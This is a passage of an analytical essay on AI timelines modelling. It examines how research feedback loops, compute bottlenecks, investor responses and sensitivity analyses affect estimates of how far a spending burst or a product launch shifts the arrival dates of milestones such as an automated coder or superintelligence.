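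Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The finding that efficiency is the tighter limit in 80% of draws is more reliable. But the central estimate is barely above the threshold and depends on counting only staff as research input. If input grows threefold, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the return on efficiency falls to 0.84 (own calculation).

In this model, extra chips become more useful as AI learns to do more tasks. Suppose a laboratory's chips can do ten times as much work as its staff. If AI can do half of all research tasks, 5% more chips raise research output by only 0.9%, because the other half still depends on people. If AI can do 90% of tasks, the same increase raises output by about 4.5% (own calculation, with Tadepalli's σ of 0.61). A late burst can therefore raise research output more than an early burst of the same percentage.

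The loop may also stall if AI improves only some kinds of algorithms. Suppose training consists of two processes that use equal compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if that process needed no compute at all, training would be only twice as efficient. In an experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, much sooner than it does for people.

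**Experiment compute.** AI systems that do research still need chips to test their ideas. Davidson and Houlden consider an AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. In their simple model, which gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, software then improves 15 times faster. Their final range, which also draws on surveys and other methods, is 2 to 32 times faster.

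The simple model assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between research labour and compute. Whitfill and Wu's estimates conflict, so they don't settle whether that is right. If the elasticity were 0.5, compute would be a bottleneck, and even unlimited researchers could only double research input. A burst of spending on chips would then be more valuable if AI added labour. With ten times as much labour, 5% more experiment compute would raise research input by 4.5%, compared with 2.4% at today's balance (own calculation).

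Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, suggest that laboratories might get around the bottleneck by running more experiments on the same chips, because better algorithms have in the past reduced the compute each experiment needs. This would not help if the useful experiments are always close in size to the largest training runs and laboratories use every efficiency gain to make those runs more capable.

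**Retraining.** A rough simulation in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* suggests that training each new generation of AI from scratch slows a software intelligence explosion. In the simulation, the explosion takes about three times as long if the first training run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if that run lasts 30 days.

Davidson and Houlden find a much smaller effect. In their version, developers use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training, halving its length each time the pace of progress doubles. If the pace would have doubled after every five doublings of software without retraining, it doubles after every six with it. The chance of three years of progress happening in one year hardly changes. However, their estimate of the initial pace already includes the delay from training, so this comparison shows only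 how retraining affects the later acceleration.

Retraining also makes small shifts less predictable. If researchers find an improvement nine days earlier, they may get it into a training run that would otherwise have started without it and gain months. But if the next run starts on the same day either way, they may gain nothing until the run after that.

### Coding first, superintelligence later

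The same event can shift some milestones more than others. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives arrival dates for both the Automated Coder and superintelligence, which it defines as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. A modeller can compare the two shifts by running the model once with the event and once without it. The simpler model from METR (2026) stops at the Superhuman AI Researcher because it does not treat research taste and software engineering as separate skills.

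The next table returns to the example with milestones at 1,000 and a million times today's effective compute.

*Date shift in days for two successive milestones (own calculation; λ = 0.5, all inputs follow capability apart from the event)*

| Event | Loop off, first | Loop off, later | Strong loop, first | Strong loop, later |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% gain in effective compute today | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
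| 5% gain just after the first milestone | 0 | 7.7 | 0 | 2.3 |
| 5% more research input from today on, at every level of capability | 26 | 53 | 15 | 20 |

When an increase in research lasts, the lead grows for as long as the increase continues. A strong loop leaves less time for the lead to grow, particularly between the milestones. The later milestone moves twice as far as the first with the loop off, but only a third further than the first with a strong loop.

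If chips and staff grow on a fixed schedule, a pulse can instead move superintelligence by less than it moves the Automated Coder. For example, a pulse that brings the Automated Coder forward by 2.3 days brings superintelligence forward by only 0.9 days if the gap between them is two years, and by 2.0 days if a strong feedback loop shortens the gap to four months (own calculation, with the same λ and growth in inputs as before).

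The loop may also work for coding but not for broader skills. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could rapidly improve at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making training code faster, while progress in judgement or learning from new situations remains slow. A burst of research on coding agents might then bring the Automated Coder forward by weeks but barely change when superintelligence arrives. They also consider the opposite possibility, that an AI built for narrow optimisation discovers a much better way to learn, which speeds up progress in everything else.

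## Which assumptions drive the answer, and how far to trust it

The worked examples gave shifts from a few hours to several weeks for spending increases of about the same size. Modellers can look for the reasons with a sensitivity analysis, in which they change a model's assumptions and measure how far the answer moves. In a one-at-a-time analysis, they move one parameter from a low value to a high one and hold the others fixed. In a joint analysis, they draw all the parameters at random, usually thousands of times. One-at-a-time results are easier to read, but they miss cases in which one parameter matters only if another is high.

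Published analyses mostly measure arrival dates, and a parameter that changes the arrival date may barely change how far extra spending shifts it. In Davidson's simulations, lowering the median training requirement for AGI from about 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP moved the median date for full automation of cognitive work from 2043 to late 2033. That change would have little effect on the shift caused by a lasting spending increase, because the requirement would be equally lower in the runs with and without the increase.

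The opposite is true of assumptions about what investors do after an event. The baseline date is the same whether the extra money disappears after a year or continues forever, but the date shift can differ tenfold.

### One shock, six assumptions

The next table covers a single event that raises research spending by 5% in its first year. In the central case, half of the percentage increase carries over from each year to the next, so f is 0.5. Inputs grow 2.5-fold a year, λ and β are both 0.5, and the milestone is five years away. All progress comes from algorithms.

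The investment elasticity, ε, is the percentage rise in research spending that follows a 1% improvement in algorithms. It is 0.5 in the central case. To count each dollar only once, the calculation assigns money attracted by the launch itself to f and money attracted by better algorithms to ε.

Any lead in algorithms shrinks at a yearly rate of

k = λ × g × (1 − ε × r)

and the extra spending n years after the event adds about λ × d × fⁿ × e^(−k(T − n)) years to the date shift, where d is the first year's increase and T is the time from the event to the milestone. Adding up the years gives a shift of 7 days in the central case.

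*Date shift from a 5% increase in research spending, changing one assumption at a time (own calculation)*

| Assumption | Central value | Values tested | Date shift (days) | Ratio | Years to a fixed milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Persistence | Half remains each year | One year only; permanent | 2.9; 28 | 9.7 | 5; 5 |
| λ | 0.5 | 0.25; 1 | 4.4; 36 | 8.0 | 10; 2.5 |
| Investment elasticity | 0.5 | 0; 1 | 3.2; 18 | 5.5 | 5; 5 |
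| Time to arrival | 5 years | 10 years; 2 years | 2.5; 10 | 4.2 | 10; 2 |
| β | 0.5 | 1; 0.25 | 4.7; 18 | 3.8 | 10; 2.5 |
| Yearly growth of inputs | 2.5-fold | 5-fold; 1.5-fold | 3.8; 12 | 3.1 | 2.8; 11 |

The date shifts assume that the milestone stays five years away, except in the row for time to arrival. The last column drops that assumption and shows how long developers would take to make algorithms 98 times as efficient (five years in the central case).

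Persistence ranks first but has no effect on the baseline arrival date. Input growth ranks last, although it moves the baseline date by more than eight years.

The ranking depends partly on the range tested for each assumption. The ranges used here are fairly ordinary. In its own model, METR draws β from 0.3 to 1 and assumes that compute growth will slow to between 1.25-fold and twofold a year after 2030. But if the arrival times in the table ran from two to 20 years, time to arrival would rank first, with a ratio of about 40 (own calculation).

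The table also leaves out the size of the event. Doubling the percentage increase roughly doubles the date shift, and disagreement about that percentage matters as much as persistence does. In the argument over ChatGPT, estimates of total AI investment in 2023 ranged from about $50 billion to $500 billion, so the same $10 billion could be an increase of anywhere from 2% to 20%.

### When one assumption depends on another

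λ's second-place ranking is misleading because its effect depends on the investment elasticity. If the elasticity is zero, raising λ from 0.25 to 1 reduces the date shift from 3.6 days to 1.8. At an elasticity of 0.5, the same change increases the shift from 4.4 days to 36 (own calculation).

The fall at zero elasticity is the same one as in the earlier hand calculation, where budgets follow the calendar. A high λ also makes algorithms improve faster, so if budgets respond to better algorithms, a larger share of spending growth comes from this response. At an elasticity of 0.5 and a λ of 1, all of the growth comes from this response, and the early lead no longer shrinks.

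β works in the same way. With an elasticity of zero, the date shift is 3.2 days whatever the value of β. Most of the effect that the table attributes to λ and β therefore comes from investors, and a modeller who fixed the elasticity at zero would conclude that β was irrelevant.

Persistence and elasticity nearly multiply each other's effects.

*Date shift in days from a 5% increase in research spending, five years before the milestone (own calculation; other assumptions as in the central case)*

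| Extra spending | Elasticity 0 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lasts one year | 0.9 | 3 | 9 |
| Halves each year | 3 | 7 | 18 |
| Is permanent | 18 | 28 | 48 |

The largest figure is about 50 times the smallest. Neither assumption concerns AI research, and the models that cover research in the most detail cover these assumptions in the least. In the AI Futures Model and METR's simpler model, the modeller enters compute as a fixed series, so even varying every parameter at random would leave out how investors respond.

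### What the published analyses found

Davidson moved each parameter of the Full Takeoff Model between a conservative and an aggressive value and recorded the effect on takeoff length, the time between AI that can automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can automate all of them. The most important parameters, in order, were:

1. The training requirement for AGI.
2. The gap between that requirement and the requirement for automating 20% of tasks.
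3. How much researchers duplicate each other's work, which λ measures.
4. The returns to software research.
5. How much easier it is to automate AI research than the rest of the economy.
6. How much the remaining human tasks hold back research.
7. How far a model can make up for less training by thinking for longer.

Epoch AI, which ran the simulations, calls this a superficial sensitivity analysis. The analysis also doesn't rank assumptions by their effect on arrival dates. If the training requirement for AGI stays fixed, a wider gap makes takeoff longer but brings AGI sooner, because weaker AI becomes useful earlier and helps with the research.

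One critic objected to applying even that conclusion to the real world, because it assumes that the gap widens while nothing else changes. Whatever makes takeoff slow, such as companies' difficulty in using AI, might also make AI less useful in research and so delay AGI. Changing one parameter at a time assumes that the parameters are independent, and the critic found plausible combinations in which takeoff was slower and AGI arrived later.

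Davidson's joint analysis allowed for some of these connections. In its random draws, fast spending growth in one area of AI usually came with fast growth in the others, and a low training requirement tended to come with faster investment growth and a smaller gap. Davidson also replaced draws that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. The median takeoff was three years, compared with five when every parameter was at its best-guess value. A joint analysis of a launch needs similar connections, because investors who respond strongly to one kind of success probably respond strongly to others. If their responses were drawn independently, strong and weak ones would offset each other and the range of date shifts would be too narrow.

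METR used a method between the two. It changed one parameter at a time but drew the others at random, and recorded the median year in which AI automates 99% of AI research and development. That year depended most on β and on how quickly gains in effective compute turn into automation. The division of research between labour and compute hardly mattered, because both inputs grow quickly in the model.

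That division matters much more when the extra money buys only chips. METR gives compute a weight of 65% to 88% in research, so 5% more experiment compute raises research input by 3.2% to 4.4%. With the 20% weight that Douglas and Verstyuk used, the same increase would raise research input by only 1%, and the date shift would be about a quarter to a third as large (own calculation).

For the tenfold compute cut, the current rate of software progress was the largest source of uncertainty, ahead of the elasticity to experiment compute. One reason is that, in the slowdown formula, faster algorithmic progress on today's inputs implies a lower β, which makes the slowdown smaller. For example, if research input triples each year and the cut reduces research effort fourfold, AI progress becomes 6.3 times slower when algorithms now improve twofold a year, and 4.9 times slower when they improve tenfold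 (own calculation).

For a lasting 5% increase in a growing industry, the rate of software progress has almost no effect, because r cancels. The elasticity to experiment compute matters for a pulse. A modeller therefore can't take the ranking of assumptions from the study of a cut and apply it to a burst.

### How the forecasts have changed

The best-known forecasts of AI arrival dates have changed by years. The reasons for each change show whether the same model's estimate of how far a burst of spending or attention shifts the date would have changed too.

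The main error in Cotra's forecast was the speed of algorithmic progress. The retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* notes that Cotra had spent less time on this than on any of the forecast's other three main parts. Later research found that measured progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks, which leave more room for improvement, than on easy ones like the image recognition task behind Cotra's estimate.

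The biological anchors, which many critics had focused on, turned out to matter little. Keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain with a planning horizon of hours to days, barely changes the forecast.

Cotra discussed which parameters mattered most and gave readers a tool for changing them, but her forecast still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that it treated algorithmic progress and the price of compute as single values instead of distributions. A joint analysis can't show how much a parameter matters if that parameter never varies. Simulations of a launch repeat this mistake if they fix investors' response at one value.

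One commenter on the retrospective suspected that ideas about what date sounded reasonable had shaped the forecast, and that a higher estimate of algorithmic progress would have been offset by changing another assumption. The reply was that hardly any other studies of algorithmic progress existed at the time, so there was little choice of which estimate to use. Estimates of date shifts raise the same suspicion because the people who make them are often defending or attacking the event in question.

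John Crox's 2025 update to the inputs of the Full Takeoff Model moved its date for full automation from about 2040 to about 2030. Using Epoch AI's newer data on compute and algorithms, which showed much faster growth, moved the date to late 2034 by itself. Assuming that AI systems of 2024 could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks reduced the effective compute needed for full automation about 5,000-fold, and by itself moved the date to 2032. The two changes together gave late 2028, which is later than the sum of their separate effects would give. Crox then allowed for slower growth in spending and for more cautious and more aggressive assumptions, which gave an average date of 2030.

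Faster growth reduces the date shift from a lasting increase, while a lower requirement leaves it nearly unchanged. The lower requirement has a much larger effect on the shift from a pulse. If budgets depend on the calendar date, a pulse moves a milestone about a hundred times as far when the milestone is ten years closer (own calculation, with λ at 0.5 and inputs growing 2.5-fold a year).

Not everyone expected revisions in this direction. Kannegieter reviewed Davidson's report at length and offered five separate arguments for moving its median dates later.

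The AI Futures team has revised its dates in both directions. Its December 2025 model moved them later, mostly because it assumes AI speeds up research less before it can fully automate coding, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. That assumption weakens the feedback loop, which affects the size of a date shift mainly by changing how much time is left before the milestone.

Early in 2026, new evidence moved Kokotajlo's median more than a year earlier. Lifland's moved by a similar amount, to mid 2030. The AI Futures Project gives two main reasons. The time horizon METR measures was doubling faster than the forecasters had thought, so Kokotajlo cut his estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 and lowered the time horizon required for an Automated Coder, at 80% reliability, from three years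 to one. At four months per doubling, the lower requirement saves about six months (own calculation). Neither reason is about spending, and the lower requirement applies equally to runs with and without a launch.

In August, Kokotajlo was struck that the model's three methods for dating the Automated Coder milestone gave nearly the same date, and took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says the forecasters may have been unconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, though they tried not to look at results while choosing parameters. The agreement also doesn't support an estimate of how far the date would shift, because all three methods use the same compute series and differ only in where they place the milestone.

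### Can a model that is wrong by years measure weeks?

A forecast that has moved by ten years may still be a usable basis for estimating a shift of two weeks, because an error in the date does not necessarily cause an equal error in the shift. Suppose a modeller expects a milestone in five years and it is really eight years away. With an elasticity of zero, the modeller would estimate that a permanent 5% increase shifts the date by 18 days, when the true shift is 19. With an elasticity of 1, a one-year pulse shifts it by nine days for either date. The error does matter for a one-year pulse with an elasticity of zero, where the modeller would estimate 22 hours and the true shift is under six (own calculation).

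The objection therefore doesn't always hold. An error about the distance to the milestone affects both runs and cancels, unless the time left changes how much of the lead survives. An error about the speed of progress also affects both runs but doesn't cancel completely. If the logarithm of inputs grows twice as fast as the modeller thinks, a permanent increase in inputs moves the date by half as many days as predicted.

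Errors about the response to the event are much more serious. They could make the date shift wrong by a factor of 50 even if the modeller predicts the arrival date correctly. The decision to make a spending increase permanent affects only the run with the event, so nothing in the baseline offsets it. The investment elasticity also adds money only in that run, because the event must first improve the algorithms.

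Errors in a model's structure can also remain after the subtraction. For example, the critic of the Full Takeoff Model found that its code calculates how hard it is to automate the easiest tasks from the gap between 20% and 100% automation. If the requirement for 20% automation stays at 10³² FLOP, raising the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ therefore lowers the requirement for 5% automation by a factor of about 12 (own calculation). In the critic's test, wake-up came about two and a half years sooner, although no assumption about the easy tasks had changed.

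Both runs in a pair would contain this error, but it could still change the date shift a great deal. This is because an event shortly before wake-up might trigger wake-up, while a later event could not. The critic rewrote the code so that the two ends of the scale no longer affected each other, and the wake-up date then did not change. Running the same shock through both versions would show how much the estimate depends on this choice.

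### What past growth cannot tell a modeller

Modellers usually estimate spending growth from recent history, which already includes the effects of ChatGPT and every other launch. More accurate forecasts would therefore not necessarily fix the assumptions about investors.

Suppose AI spending has grown 2.5-fold a year for several years. It might have grown that fast without any particular product. Or it might only have doubled each year, with one successful product a year permanently raising it by another 25%. Both explanations fit the spending figures perfectly.

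Under the first explanation, removing last year's product doesn't change the milestone date. Under the second, removing it delays the milestone by 89 days if later products keep spending growing 2.5-fold a year, or by 118 days (own calculation) if it was the last of its kind and spending only doubles each year from now on.

The same problem affects simulations of future events. If past launches caused part of the growth, a baseline that extends the trend already includes an average launch every year. The modeller should then add only the new launch's spending above that average, because adding all of it would count part of the money twice.

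Historical data doesn't reveal the investment elasticity either. Spending and capability have both grown exponentially, so we can't tell from the data whether spending responds to capability or just rises with time. λ and β are similarly hard to separate in data where research input and efficiency rise together.

The AI Futures Model had a related problem because its developers, to save computing time, assumed that AI was not yet speeding up research. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says they dropped this assumption in August because the speedup is starting to become noticeable. Keeping the assumption would have made the predicted date too early.

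In the earlier recalibration example, effective compute grows tenfold a year and an Automated Coder needs 1,000 times today's level. If growth without AI's help were only eightfold, the model under the old assumption would put the requirement at 512 times today's level and predict a date about three and a half months too early (own calculation). The error arises because the model would add AI's help to a trend that already included it.

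A test against past data could expose some of these mistakes. METR thinks such a test of its model is probably not feasible, because AI automated so little research before 2025. One commenter replied that the change during 2025 was already informative. If AI automated at most 20% of the work at the start of that year and 37.5% at the end, automation was rising quickly, which counts against the slowest forecasts. Extending that pace along METR's S-shaped curve gives 99% automation in late 2031 (own calculation), close to METR's median of mid 2032. But passing such a test would show only that a model predicted what happened, because nobody can observe the arrival date in a world without ChatGPT.

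### Data that would help

Modellers will probably never be able to detect the effect of a single launch in yearly spending totals. If spending varies by 50% from year to year for other reasons, as Habryka guessed, they would need about 400 similar events to detect an average effect of 5% with reasonable confidence (own calculation).

Plans that companies made before a launch, such as chip orders, construction schedules and budgets, would be more useful because they record what each company expected to spend. Comparing them with plans revised a few weeks after the launch would give an estimate of the immediate increase. Comparing them with actual spending two or three years later would show how much of the increase lasted and how much was spending that would have happened later anyway. The first comparison would work only if the launch was the main news in those weeks, and later events would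 make the second less reliable.

To estimate the investment elasticity, a modeller needs cases in which capability and spending do not rise together. One such case could be a technical advance that reaches one company months before its rivals. If investors then give that company more money, the increase shows how they respond to better AI, though some of the money may come from the rivals and add nothing to the industry's total.

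Interruptions to the supply of chips could help researchers estimate λ and β. If a factory closure or a new export rule suddenly reduced the number of experiments one laboratory could run, how quickly its algorithms fell behind would show how strongly research depends on compute. Laboratories would have to publish how they divide their compute between experiments, training and AI assistants, and measure algorithmic efficiency the same way before and after the interruption.

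The strength of the feedback loop is perhaps the easiest to study. METR suggests repeating controlled trials of how much AI speeds up programmers, asking laboratory staff about their productivity, and counting how many tasks AI takes over each year. These measurements would improve forecasts of the arrival date, which also matters for pulses. But a good record of what happened to the money would improve the estimate of a launch's effect more.
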